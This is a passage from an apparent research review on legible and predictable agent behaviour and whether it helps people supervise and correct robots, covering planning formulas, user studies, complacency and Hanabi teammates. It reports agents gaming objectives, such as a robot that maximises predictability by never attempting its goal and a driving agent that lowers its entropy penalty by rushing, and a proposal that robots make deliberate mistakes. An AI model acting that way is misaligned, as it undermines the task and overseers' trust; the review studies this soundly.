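$$\mathcal{P}_t(\mathbf{a}) = P(a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_T \mid S, G, a_1, \ldots, a_t)$$

Here $S$ is the starting state, $G$ is the goal and $T$ is the number of actions. Legible motion shows an observer which goal the agent has, but in this case she already knows the goal, for example that a robot will clear a table, and wants to know the order in which it will remove the items. The planner can therefore change both the beginning and the end of the plan.

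To calculate this probability, one divides the probability of the whole plan by the total probability of all plans that begin with the same $t$ actions. If the cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its steps, the cost of the first $t$ steps appears in every term and cancels, which leaves

$$\mathcal{P}_t(\mathbf{a}) = \frac{e^{-\beta c(a_{t+1:T})}}{\sum_{\tilde a} e^{-\beta c(\tilde a_{t+1:T})}}$$

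where the sum now covers every way of finishing the task from the state that the agent has reached. A plan scores well if its remainder is much cheaper than any other way to finish. When $t$ is zero, the best plan is simply the cheapest one. When $t$ is larger, the cost of the first steps does not count at all, so the planner will accept an expensive beginning if it makes the rest clear.

### A route with five targets

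Fisac and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to visit five targets on a floor. The shortest route starts at target 5. Target 4 is then the obvious next stop, but the order of targets 1, 2 and 3 remains unclear. If the robot starts at target 1 instead, an observer can expect it to continue with 2, 3, 4 and 5.

An invented layout shows how large the effect can be. Targets 1, 2 and 3 stand in a row, 2 metres apart. Target 4 is 3 metres in front of target 2, and target 5 is 2 metres beyond target 4 in the same direction. The robot starts 3 metres to the side of the midpoint between targets 4 and 5, on the same side as target 1.

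The shortest route goes to target 5, then target 4, then along the row from either end, and is 12.8 metres long. With $\beta$ at 1 per metre, an observer who has seen the robot go to target 5 is 94% sure that target 4 comes next, but she gives the robot's actual order a probability of only 34%, because it could start the row at either end. If the robot goes to target 1 first, its first move is 4.1 metres instead of 3.2 and the whole route is 13.7 metres, but she gives the right order a probability of 55%. With $\beta$ at 2, she gives the right order 46% if the robot starts with target 5 and 90% if it starts with target 1.

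The length of the first move cancels out of the formula, so the formula also gives 55% for a robot that goes first to target 3, at the far end of the row, even though that route is 16 metres long. A planner would need a separate rule to prefer the shorter route.

The result also holds if the observer, instead of comparing whole routes, expects the robot always to go to the nearest remaining target. If it goes to target 1 first, she correctly forecasts 2, 3, 4 and 5. If it goes to target 5 first, she forecasts 4 and then 2, which is wrong because the shortest route starts the row at one end.

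The exact sum is quick to calculate for four remaining targets, which can be visited in 24 orders, but slow for nine, which can be visited in 362,880. Fisac and colleagues therefore include only the shortest remaining routes in the sum. In 270 random layouts, this shortcut gave the same plan as the exact calculation in 242 cases when the observer sees one move and in 263 when she sees two.

There is also a version for continuous motion, in which the robot should move to a place from which the best remaining path is much better than any alternative. Given two passages, for example, it should take the narrower one, since that leaves it fewer ways to continue. A narrow passage also leaves less room for error, which the formula does not account for.

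### Forecasting the rest of a route

Fisac and colleagues tested the method online with 242 people and analysed the answers of the 200 who passed the attention checks. Participants first practised finding the quickest route through a set of targets, then predicted the order in which three robots would visit their remaining targets. One robot took the shortest route, another maximized t-predictability for one observed move, and the third maximized it for two. Each participant saw zero, one or two moves before answering, and this number stayed the same throughout.

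People forecast a robot's moves best when they had seen as many moves as its planner assumed. Those who had seen no moves did best with the shortest route, and those who had seen one did best with the robot that planned for one. After two moves, people did best with the robot that planned for two, but its lead over the robot that planned for one was not statistically significant.

The model's probability of a correct forecast also correlated strongly (0.87) with the share of people who forecast correctly, across layouts, robots and numbers of moves. Some of this correlation probably reflects how many targets were left. With five targets, there are 120 possible orders before the first move and only six after the second, so both the model and the participants would do better later on.

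The experiment favoured the method in two ways. The researchers used the 15 layouts with the largest theoretical gains, out of 176 that met their other criteria, so the gains in a typical layout would be smaller. The practice phase also taught participants to think in terms of quickest routes, as the observer model assumes they do. People without that practice might not expect a robot to take the quickest route.

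Participants disliked first moves that made no sense to them. Those who saw two moves predicted the two-move robot well but did not prefer it to the one-move robot, and some complained of its "weird starting points". One participant who saw fewer moves wrote, "I want to beat this robot against a wall." Fisac and colleagues suspect that planning for a weighted mix of zero, one and two observed moves would work best in practice.

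In a second study, 14 people had to act on their forecasts. A wheeled robot visited five power sources projected on the floor. Each participant drove a small toy robot with a smartphone and had to jam the sensors at the third, fourth and fifth power sources before the wheeled robot reached them. Each person completed four trials with a robot that took the shortest route and four with one that planned for one observed move. The researchers included some layouts that did not suit their method, in which online participants had forecast the shortest route better.

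With the robot that planned for one observed move, people completed the task more often ($p < 0.001$) and jammed the sensors in the right order more often ($p < 0.01$). Twelve of the 14 participants preferred that robot. Fisac and colleagues report statistical tests for these results but not the success rates, so it is hard to say how much a partner gains.

### Forecasting one step at a time

If chance affects the agent's movements, nobody can foresee their exact sequence, so requiring an observer to forecast all the remaining movements is too strict. Lepers and colleagues instead reward the agent at each step according to how likely the observer is to guess its next action. They build on the observer-aware Markov decision process, which Miura and Zilberstein proposed in 2021. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task in reinforcement learning, consists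 of states, actions and rewards. In the observer-aware version, the reward also depends on what an observer believes.

The observer's belief about a hidden goal depends on everything the agent has done so far, so the number of histories a planner has to consider grows exponentially. Lepers and colleagues avoid this problem because their observer guesses only the next action, based only on the current state. Standard algorithms can therefore solve the task. The resulting agents prefer corridors to open rooms, and in rooms they head for a wall and follow it.

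Lepers and colleagues tested these agents with 20 people and analysed the results from 19. Participants watched a robot cross seven mazes and pressed an arrow key to predict each move. One robot chose at random among equally good moves, one broke ties by a fixed order of preference, and one planned its moves to be predictable. The table gives the average number of wrong predictions per person, with the six smaller mazes added together.

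| Robot | Largest maze: model | Largest maze: people | Other six mazes: model | Other six mazes: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among ties | 10.5 | 12.8 | 18.1 | 19.3 |
| Fixed order of preference | 10.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 7.1 |
| Planned to be predictable | 2.7 | 2.3 | 11.2 | 8.0 |

In the largest maze, the planned robot took 86 steps, only two more than the shortest route, and people made less than a quarter as many errors as with the fixed order. But in the other six mazes, people did slightly better with the fixed order. They quickly learned the robot's habit, which the model did not allow for, and made only about half the errors the model predicted. Lepers and colleagues had designed the largest maze so that knowing the habit would help little. A simple, consistent habit may therefore work as well as a planner with an observer model, if people have time to learn it and the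 surroundings let them use it.

People also made errors that the model did not predict. They often guessed wrongly when the planned robot changed direction, and after one wrong guess they were likely to make another, because they had planned their answers several moves ahead. Many said the robot's initial choice could be surprising.

A reward for predictability alone can make an agent avoid its task. In an example from the same paper, a robot can choose between an action that reaches the goal 10% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it is, and an action that always leaves it there. The observer assumes that the robot will try to reach the goal, but her best forecast of its next position is always that it will stay put. If the robot keeps trying, that forecast will be wrong once, when it reaches the goal. The robot gets the best possible score by never trying, because then the forecast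 is always right.

### Legible policies

When the observer doesn't know what the agent is trying to do, the agent can choose actions that reveal it. The method that Faria and colleagues use replaces the reward of the task with a legible reward. For an agent with goal $n$ that takes action $a$ in state $x$, this is

$$r_{\text{leg}}(x,a) = \frac{P(x,a \mid r_n)}{\sum_m P(x,a \mid r_m)}$$

where $P(x,a \mid r_m)$ is the probability of that action if the agent were pursuing goal $m$. (They print a simplified form without the denominator, but the reward measures legibility only if it compares the agent's goal with the others.) Suppose a step to the right has a probability of 0.6 under the agent's own goal and 0.2 under each of two others. Its legible reward is 0.6. A step up with a probability of only 0.3 under the agent's own goal and zero under the others has a reward of 1, so the agent will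 tend to go up. The formula judges each action separately, whereas a person would also remember the earlier ones.

Faria and colleagues tested this reward in simulated teams of two, in which a leader knew the order of the targets and a follower had to infer each one from the leader's moves. In a foraging task, both agents had to reach the same food to collect it. With a legible leader, the follower recognized the next target about half a step to one step sooner on small grids and 8 to 17 steps sooner on large ones. These teams also finished significantly faster on five of seven grid sizes.

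In a task where the team hunted seven fleeing prey, the legible leader reduced the average time from about 113 steps to 90 on the smallest grid but made no difference on the two larger ones. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader that takes time to signal its intentions gives the prey more chance to cluster. People might benefit less than the followers in both tasks, which were programs that inferred goals by Bayes' rule, as the legible reward assumes an observer does.

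For agents with no single target, such as a vehicle that has to keep to a certain kind of surface, the observer has to recognize the policy instead of a goal. Persiani and Hellström, in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, add this kind of legibility to an agent after training. Trained agents often choose actions by their Q-values, which estimate the total future reward of each action. The legible version is

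$$Q_{\text{leg}}(\pi_R, s, a) = Q_R(\pi_R, s, a) + \alpha \log P_R^H(\pi_R \mid a, s)$$

where $\pi_R$ is the agent's actual policy, $P_R^H$ is the probability that the modelled observer gives to it after seeing action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ sets how much legibility counts. If the observer has four policies in mind and all of them would choose the action equally often, she gives the actual policy 25% and the action loses $1.39\alpha$. If only the actual policy would choose the action, it loses nothing. Because training stays the same, engineers can try a different observer model without training the agent again.

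*The Mirror Agent Model*, an overview of Persiani and Hellström's work, reports a test of this in simulated tunnels with obstacles and patches of four colours, where the agent earned reward only on its own colour. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 5, the legibility score rose from 0.30 to 0.51, because the agent avoided patches that would have suggested another policy. But the share of tunnels it completed without hitting an obstacle fell from 99% to 87%. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the score was 0.44 and the agent completed 96% of tunnels, so most of the gain in legibility came with only a small drop in completed tunnels. But even a rise in collisions from 1% to 4% of runs may be too much for an agent that shares its space with people.

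These tests used a modelled observer with the same Q-values as the agent. This lets the agent use itself as the model, but it assumes that the observer knows as well as the agent does which actions lead to the most reward. Persiani and Hellström acknowledge that this may not be true in general and suggest that the agent could explain its model to her first. An agent can also use words to make its intention clear. In a user study with a different kind of agent, a robot that announced parts of its plan, people guessed its intention much sooner when it named the most informative actions first instead of going through the plan in order.

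### Working with a legible robot

The best-known test of legible motion with people is in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015). Eighteen people prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with three kinds of motion. Functional motion only had to reach the cup without a collision, predictable motion took an efficient path, and legible motion exaggerated the path to show the robot's target.

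When two cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the total time for the order did not differ significantly. Some participants who guessed early then looked back at the robot to check, which lost part of the time they had gained. When the cups stood far apart, the two kinds of motion worked equally well. Functional motion was the worst, but the researchers had deliberately chosen its least legible examples.

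One participant noticed that the robot took the cups in the same order every time and then identified the cup almost at once, even though the robot was using functional motion. The fixed order of tasks helped this person more than the shape of the movement could.

Participants did not separate predictability from legibility in their ratings. The two ratings correlated at 0.91 across all three kinds of motion, and people tended to rate legible motion as slightly more predictable than the motion designed to be predictable. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people had come to believe they would have expected whichever motion made their work easier. In a follow-up, 16 people first thought about how the robot would reach for a cup they knew was its target, then watched both motions without a task to do. They chose the predictable motion as closer to their expectation about 70% of the time.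 Ratings given after working with a robot may therefore reflect how useful its motion was rather than how well people could have predicted it.

### Comparing legibility methods

Researchers have proposed many formulas for legible motion and usually test each against one alternative, on motions that the formula itself generated. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, compared ten methods on the same motions. They hand-designed eight reaching movements for a robot arm, cut each off after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its path, and asked 640 people which of three objects the robot was reaching for. They then correlated each method's score with the share of correct guesses.

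Most correlations had a magnitude of about 0.5. The method with the strongest correlation uses people's guesses in its calculation, so it saves little effort. The other methods' correlations may come partly from the test's design. People generally guessed better after seeing more of the path, so any score that rises as the hand nears its target will correlate with how well they guessed.

The same design explains why every method that scores motions by a reward had a negative correlation. These methods subtract a penalty for long paths, and the path grows as a movement progresses, so the penalty rose as people's guesses improved. This would matter less when comparing complete paths to the same object, but it shows that a penalty meant to keep motion efficient can outweigh the legibility term.

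Nearly all such tests use a few well-spaced objects. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch real robot arms reach for one of five objects in a row or one of 20 in a cluttered arrangement, and guess the target. They compared an established method with a new one that pulls the hand towards its target and pushes it away from everything else. The two methods did equally well with five objects. With 20, people's guesses were much further from the right object under both methods, but the new method did significantly better, especially early in the movement.

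Some of the drop in the cluttered scene was unavoidable, since people had more objects to choose from and more distant ones to pick by mistake. The difference between the methods is more informative because it did not appear in the test with five objects. Exaggeration works by moving the hand away from the other candidates, but in a crowded scene, moving away from one object often brings the hand closer to another.

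Smoothness and legibility can conflict. The new method made the target easier to guess, but most of the participants who suggested improvements wanted smoother movements and found its sharp turns confusing.

### Where the observer stands

A person's viewpoint also affects what she can infer. If a robot's arm swings to the right to show that it is reaching for the right-hand object, someone opposite the robot can see the swing. Someone at the side, looking along the line between the two objects, sees one object behind the other and may not notice the swing.

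Wallkotter and colleagues showed 102 people the first half of two simulated movements from one of three angles. How often people guessed correctly about the same movement depended on the angle. Of the ten methods, only one models the observer's viewpoint, and another accounts for it indirectly by relying on people's guesses. The other eight give a movement the same score from every angle.

The method that models the observer's viewpoint agreed with people less well than several that ignore it, because it builds on Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, which wrongly rated the straighter of the two movements as more legible. The test had only two movements, so it is weak evidence about how the methods rank. But it suggests that modelling the observer's viewpoint does not help much if the model is wrong about what the observer expects.

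## Does predictable behaviour help people supervise and correct agents?

Most people in the experiments so far only had to say where a robot was going or what it would do next. A supervisor also has to decide whether to step in. She can leave a failure uncorrected or interrupt an action that would have succeeded. Predictable behaviour could reduce both errors, because she would know sooner where the agent was heading. But it could also lead her to check less and miss more failures.

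### Correcting a robot arm

The most direct test so far comes from *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Sixty people supervised a robot arm whose task was to place coloured shapes in holes of the same colour. Each person watched 64 attempts and could grab the arm at any time and push it towards the right hole.

Without help, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half of the participants and in 75% for the other half. In half of its failures it headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest it headed for a spot on the workbench near the right hole. The arm also moved in one of three ways: predictably, legibly according to Dragan and Srinivasa's score, or illegibly, heading first towards holes that it was not going to use. Each of the six combinations had ten participants.

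Participants believed that the arm was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact, the arm followed a script, and everyone received the maximum payment. The script kept the failure rate constant, which a robot that learned could not have done. But it also meant that the arm never improved, however often participants corrected it, and some of them may have noticed.

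Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the more competent arm, so they would correct it later and overlook more of its failures. They expected people to interrupt the less competent arm too often. They also expected legible motion to make people more accurate with both arms.

People corrected the more competent arm earlier than the less competent one, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues expected. The more competent arm still had 14% of its path left when people corrected it with predictable motion and 16% with legible motion, compared with 5% and 4% for the less competent arm. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

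Unnecessary corrections may also explain part of this. By the reported rates, they made up about a quarter of the corrections to the more competent arm and less than 1% of those to the other arm. Someone who interrupts an arm on its way to the right hole is not reacting to a mistake, so the two averages combine reactions to mistakes and unnecessary interruptions in different proportions. The timing tests also treat 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent, which, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, may make the results look more certain than they are.

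### Which failures people missed

According to the paper, people missed 11.3% of the necessary corrections with the less competent arm and 2.8% with the more competent one. The researchers had again expected the opposite, but these figures conflict with others in the same paper.

The paper also reports that failures made up 4.1% of the less competent arm's uncorrected attempts, but its other rates give about 26%. The arm would fail in 48 of its 64 attempts and succeed in 16. Someone who missed 11.3% of the failures would leave 5.4 failures and about 15.7 successes uncorrected. The table shows the same check for both arms.

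| | Arm that succeeds in 25% of attempts | Arm that succeeds in 75% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Missed corrections, as a share of failures (reported) | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Unnecessary corrections, as a share of successes (reported) | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Failures among uncorrected attempts (reported) | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Failures among uncorrected attempts, calculated from the first two rows | 26% | 1.0% |
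| The same calculation with the two figures in the first row exchanged | 7.9% | 4.0% |

The last row almost matches the values reported in the third row if the two arms are swapped there too. The paper therefore seems to have swapped the arms in its figures for missed corrections and for failures among uncorrected attempts.

The number of corrections supports this reading. The paper reports 1,411 corrections to the less competent arm, which would otherwise have failed 1,440 times across its 30 supervisors. Including unnecessary corrections, the total would have been only about 1,290 if the supervisors had missed 11.3% of these failures, and about 1,410 if they had missed 2.8%.

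If the labels are swapped, people missed about one in nine failures of the arm that usually succeeded and only one in 36 of the arm that usually failed, the pattern Wang and colleagues originally predicted. People also more often interrupted the more competent arm when they didn't need to. The paper's conclusion that people withhold necessary corrections from an incompetent robot would then be wrong.

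Practice does not explain the gap in missed corrections. People missed more in the first half of the session than in the second, but when the researchers left out the first 32 attempts, the two rates were still 8.2% and 0.8%. The uncertainty of the outcome does not explain the gap either. One arm succeeded in 25% of attempts and the other in 75%, and both rates have an entropy of 0.81 bits per attempt, so the outcomes were equally hard to predict. The arms differed in how often the supervisor had something to correct.

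### Whether the type of motion mattered

The type of motion had no significant effect on how many corrections people missed or made needlessly. Even illegible motion, which was meant to mislead, did not make people significantly less accurate. Legible motion also did not lead to clearly earlier corrections than predictable motion. With the more competent arm, people stepped in after an average of 13.6 seconds for legible motion and 13.5 seconds for predictable motion.

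The study was too small to rule out an effect of motion type on supervision. Only 20 people saw each type, so a comparison between two types has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. For missed corrections, that is roughly seven percentage points, about the average rate for the whole study. Legible motion would therefore have had to prevent nearly all the misses for a significant result to be reasonably certain.

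The task also gave people little reason to use early information. They usually corrected the arm when it had covered at least 84% of its path, and by then its target is clear whichever path it takes. Legible motion would probably help more if a supervisor had to decide in the first few seconds, for example because a late correction would cause damage. Legible motion shows which hole the arm is aiming for, so it doesn't help when the arm aims for the right hole but misses by a few centimetres.

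Wang and colleagues also compared how precisely people placed the arm in each correction with the physical effort they put in, since learning algorithms often assume that people trade one for the other. The correlations were positive in all six groups but small, between 0.01 and 0.18. With the less competent arm, the correlation was weaker for legible motion (0.01) than for predictable motion (0.18), and the difference had a $p$-value of 0.0075. But this was one of eleven comparisons, and under the multiple-testing correction the researchers use elsewhere, the smallest of the eleven $p$-values would have to be below 0.0045. The result is therefore weak evidence that legible motion affects how carefully people correct a robot.

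### Handing over control

A person can also supervise a robot while steering it. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, 15 people used a game controller to guide a robot arm to one of two small boxes, 8 cm apart. The robot helped them reach the box it inferred they wanted, taking either the direct path or a legible one. Each person completed five trials with each kind of motion.

When the robot arm used legible motion, leaving the shortest path to make its target clear, people's controller commands were 27% smaller on average. The longer path increased trial time by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. On a scale of 1 to 10, average ratings rose from 5.1 to 8.3 for how intuitive the robot was and from 5.3 to 8.2 for collaboration.

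The system is meant for people with motor impairments, for whom less effort is a benefit in itself. It is harder to say whether they also supervised the robot better. Someone might steer less because she has seen that the robot understood her, which is sensible delegation, or because the robot looks confident, which may be complacency. Measured effort is the same in both cases, and the difference shows only when the robot is wrong. The researchers did not directly test what happens when it is confidently wrong.

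Researchers warn that when a robot arm shares control with its user and heads for the wrong object, legible motion could make the mistake more obvious but also harder to override. The system gives the robot more authority as it becomes more confident and gets closer to the object. At the extreme, the user's command counts for 20% and the robot's for 80%. If the user then pushes at full speed in the opposite direction, the arm still moves towards the wrong object at 60% of full speed. Pushing back should lower the robot's confidence and return some authority to the user, but this takes longer the more certain the robot was. To benefit from noticing a mistake early, the user also needs enough control to correct it.

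In the same project's two-dimensional simulation, some participants found the strongest setting for legible motion too assertive. Participants rated it as more intuitive than the medium setting but, on average, no better to collaborate with (6.95 against 7.00). Control effort was about the same in both settings, so making the robot's intention even clearer brought little further benefit.

### Performance, preference and trust

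People don't necessarily perform better with a robot they like working with. A virtual-reality experiment varied the speed and path predictability of a simulated industrial robot while people completed tasks alongside it. People reported higher perceived risk, anxiety and workload when the robot moved faster and when its path was less predictable. Workload rose significantly between 750 and 1,400 mm per second, though both speeds are well above the 250 mm per second maximum that safety guidance sets for such work. Anxiety may make someone a worse supervisor or a more alert one, so these ratings alone can't show which robot is safer to supervise.

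Popular accounts sometimes blur this distinction. KAN's *Human beings and robots*, from a German commission for occupational safety and standards, describes a drinks-order experiment in which working time was shortest, and people's ratings were best, when the robot's arm followed a curve that revealed its target. This appears to be the tea-order study by Dragan and colleagues, in which total time did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion.

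Predictable timing can also improve performance. In *The role of predictability in cooperative and competitive joint action* (2017), people's ability to respond quickly depended on how predictable their partner's responses were. Predictability helped when partners were cooperating, but unpredictability was the better strategy when competing. The effect was similar when a drawing of a hand replaced the partner, so it did not depend on subtle body language. However, responding quickly to a partner who is doing the right thing is easier than recognizing that the partner has made a mistake.

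Researchers can use the card game Hanabi to study more closely how people react to learned partners. Two players work together to stack cards of each of five colours in numerical order, for up to 25 points. Each player sees her partner's cards but not her own, and on each turn she can play a card, discard one or give a limited hint. She therefore has to work out why her partner acted as it did, without being able to ask.

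In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and three with Other-Play, which was trained by reinforcement learning to play with unfamiliar partners. The players were not told which partner was which. Scores did not differ significantly ($p = 0.71$), but people preferred SmartBot on every question about teamwork, trust, understanding and skill. They were split on which partner caused more mental work.

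Some players even preferred the partner with which they scored less. Three people reached 24 points in at least one game with Other-Play, and their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference, so choosing a partner by their ratings would have meant choosing the one with the lower scores.

Experienced Hanabi players rated Other-Play lower than novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. The researchers suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which an unfamiliar style of play prevents. Experience correlated more strongly with the score in games with SmartBot (0.25) than with Other-Play (0.19), which fits this explanation, but the difference is small and may be chance.

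Agents trained with Other-Play can also behave regularly in ways that people cannot use. Some use a hint about colour to tell the partner to discard her fifth card. Another agent that shares the convention can rely on it, but a person has no reason to guess it and would need many games to discover it. One participant, whose hints the agent kept ignoring, said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." People sometimes reported a low workload with Other-Play only because they had given up on working with it, so they may fail to supervise an agent and still rate it favourably.

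MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that players found the learned agent "unpredictable, unreliable, and untrustworthy". But the researchers measured predictability by asking players how reliable the agent was as a teammate, not by asking them to forecast its moves. A player who could foresee what the agent would do could still call it unreliable because she thought it played badly.

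### What people value in a partner

A larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), shows that people do not reject all learned partners. Each of its 241 participants played four games with each of two agents from a pool of eight, and rated them after each set of games. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings for teamwork. In its basic form, this method produces an agent that acts only on what the game itself reveals, without private conventions, so its partner has a fair chance of working out its reasons from the cards.

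The researchers also measured the agents' behaviour in games with other programs and compared it with people's ratings. Among the seven agents that did not play at random, ratings rose with the entropy of single actions, with a correlation of 0.30. Ratings should fall as this entropy rises if regular behaviour makes a better partner. Across all eight agents, including the one that chose its moves at random, the correlation was close to zero.

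An agent can use many different moves and still be easy to follow if the situation explains each of them. In support of this, people preferred agents whose moves depended more closely on the state of the game. Siu and colleagues point out that the relationship may reverse in other work, such as manufacturing, where people may want a partner that does the same thing every time.

These correlations are less certain than their small $p$-values imply. Each agent has only one entropy value, so hundreds of ratings are compared with just seven or eight values. Any other difference between the agents, such as how well they play, could produce the same pattern. The rating also sums six answers, which cover trust, teamwork and understanding as well as predictability, so it cannot show whether people found the varied agents harder to predict.

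The team's score predicted the ratings only weakly. Without the random agent, the correlation was 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Measuring only how much people like a learned agent therefore reveals little about how well they work with it, and vice versa.

### Complacency

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported what they called the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. They compared people monitoring an automated system whose reliability stayed constant with people monitoring one whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at detecting the system's failures.

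Complacency can develop even if each decision to look away is reasonable. Suppose each check takes a supervisor away from other work for one minute, while a missed failure loses her 50 minutes. If she uses a simple rule that puts the chance of failure at $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ actions without one, her estimate falls from 50% at the start to about 8% after ten actions and 2% after 48. At that point a check takes as much time as it is expected to save, so she stops checking.

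If the agent's true failure rate is one in 40 actions, each check is still worth making. But there is a 30% chance that the first 48 actions will all succeed, which may lead the supervisor to stop checking. She would then no longer see the failures that would change her mind. A system whose reliability varies has worse periods, which may remind her to keep checking.

Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether reliability was constant or varied. Complacency in their experiments therefore depended on people dividing their attention among tasks. This makes it difficult to apply results from laboratory studies of robots to workplaces. Wang and colleagues' participants only had to watch the arm, and those who used the legible controller had only one box to reach. A warehouse worker who supervises several robots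 while packing boxes is more like the participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments who had several tasks and missed failures.

Constant reliability also differs from smooth or regular action, because a robot's failure rate can be steady or change from hour to hour however smoothly it moves. The experiment shows that a constant failure rate can make people worse supervisors. Smooth movement might have the same effect if people take it as a sign of competence, but this is an open question.

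Wang and colleagues suggest that a highly competent robot might occasionally make deliberate, harmless mistakes to lower people's expectations and so reduce unnecessary corrections. These mistakes might also keep supervisors alert, as the varying system seems to have done for Parasuraman and colleagues' participants. But a supervisor could learn to recognize and ignore them, and the robot would become less useful and less trustworthy if she found out they were deliberate.

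### Do regular patterns make mistakes stand out?

One reply to the worry about complacency is that when agents usually follow a regular pattern, a departure from it is easier to notice and is much stronger evidence of a fault. Suppose one agent in a hundred is faulty, and a faulty agent departs from the pattern on half of its steps. If a normal agent departs on only 1% of steps, seeing a single departure raises the probability of a fault from 1% to 34%. If a normal agent departs on 30% of steps, seeing one raises the probability to less than 2%.

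Planton and colleagues' experiments with tones give some support to the idea that predictable behaviour helps supervisors. People caught wrong tones more easily in sequences with a simple pattern, but they were listening for errors and had nothing else to do. The advantage of a regular pattern disappears if people stop paying attention. Suppose a supervisor watches an irregular agent 90% of the time and recognizes half of the failures she sees, so she catches 45% of all failures. If she recognizes 95% of the failures she sees with a regular agent, she catches more overall only if she watches more than about 47% of the time. An experiment to settle the question for a particular agent would have to measure how much of the time people watch and what share of failures they recognize while watching, preferably with people who also have other work.

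A regular pattern also helps people notice a failure only if the failure breaks the pattern. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the arm often failed by carrying a shape smoothly to a hole of the wrong colour. The movement looked normal, so the supervisor could find the mistake only by comparing the colours. Smoother motion would not have helped her, and might have made the action look deliberate. A person approving a software agent's steps has the same difficulty when the agent does the wrong task in its usual orderly way.

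People notice mistakes that break a rule they already know. In the larger Hanabi study, players could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. When they pressed it after the agent played a card, 43% of the time the agent should have known it could not play that card. When they pressed it after a discard, 13% of the time the agent should have known it could have played the card. Yet when the agents played with other programs, all but the random agent made each of these mistakes in about 1% of their moves or fewer. Players did not need to know an agent's strategy to object to such a move. The figures do not measure how many of the mistakes players caught.

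### Mistakes that follow a rule

An agent's mistakes may be predictable, which makes them easier to catch. For example, a sorting robot might handle four colours equally often and fail on every blue piece but no others, so that it succeeds 75% of the time. A supervisor who knows this can catch every failure by checking only the blue pieces, a quarter of the total. If another robot succeeds equally often but fails at random, she has to check every piece.

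Wang and colleagues could not test this advantage because they spread the failures across colours and attempts to avoid bias. Their participants had to watch every attempt, as they would with a robot that fails at random. Participants might miss fewer failures if the robot's failures followed a rule, but the researchers did not estimate how many fewer.

The supervisor has to discover the rule first. If the robot's failures were unrelated to colour, four failures would all involve the same colour only once in 64 times, so after four blue failures she could be fairly confident that blue was the problem. That would take about 16 attempts with the robot that fails in a quarter of attempts, but about 4,000 if it failed only once in 1,000. A simple pattern of failure is therefore easiest to learn when the agent fails often. With a dependable agent, she would need someone to tell her the rule, which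 they could learn from tests that deliberately look for failures, for example.

A supervisor who has learned which mistakes a robot makes can also be misled when the robot changes. Suppose a software update fixes the fault with blue pieces but introduces the same fault with green ones. The robot is as accurate as before, but a supervisor who checks only the blue pieces now catches none of its failures. She might do better with a robot that fails at random, because she would not have learned to ignore the green pieces. An operator who relies on predictable mistakes therefore has to test for new ones after every update and tell the supervisors what has changed.

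## Does predictable behaviour reduce accidents?

Predictable behaviour might prevent accidents by improving supervision. It might also help other drivers, pilots and bystanders, who act on what they expect a machine to do, and an agent that learns to be predictable may become more careful. Researchers who train agents to be predictable have seldom counted accidents, but their experiments with simulated driving come close to doing so.

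### Two ways for a simulated car to become predictable

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested their entropy-rate penalty, PARL, in a simulator where an agent drives among other cars, earning reward for speed and losing it for collisions. The table compares an ordinary PPO agent with one trained under the strongest penalty ($k = 1$).

| | Highway: PPO | Highway: PARL | Roundabout: PPO | Roundabout: PARL |
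|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy rate | −0.88 | −1.51 | −0.23 | −2.21 |
| Average speed | 5.62 | 5.05 | 2.80 | 3.79 |
| Steps per episode | 24.4 | 29.6 | 32.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward per episode | 18.9 | 20.9 | 29.3 | 16.8 |

On the highway, the predictable agent slowed down and stopped overtaking, but in the roundabout it drove about a third faster than the ordinary agent. Jarne Ornia and colleagues explain that the roundabout is the main source of complexity, so the agent crosses it as fast as possible.

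A driver can lower the entropy rate either by acting more predictably in difficult situations or by rushing through them, because the rate is an average over time. Suppose a trip has 20 easy steps with 1 bit of uncertainty each and 10 difficult steps with 3 bits each, an average of 1.67 bits. A careful driver who reduces the difficult steps to 2 bits lowers the average to 1.33. A driver who rushes through the difficult part in five steps, still at 3 bits each, lowers it to 1.4. A penalty on the entropy rate therefore falls by almost the same amount for both drivers, although the first has become safer and the second probably has not.

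### How many episodes ended in a crash

Jarne Ornia and colleagues do not report how often the cars crashed, but episode length gives an indication. In the simulator's code, published by the Farama Foundation, a highway episode ends only when the agent's car crashes or time runs out, unless an optional rule about leaving the road is switched on. An average length below the time limit therefore means that some episodes ended in crashes.

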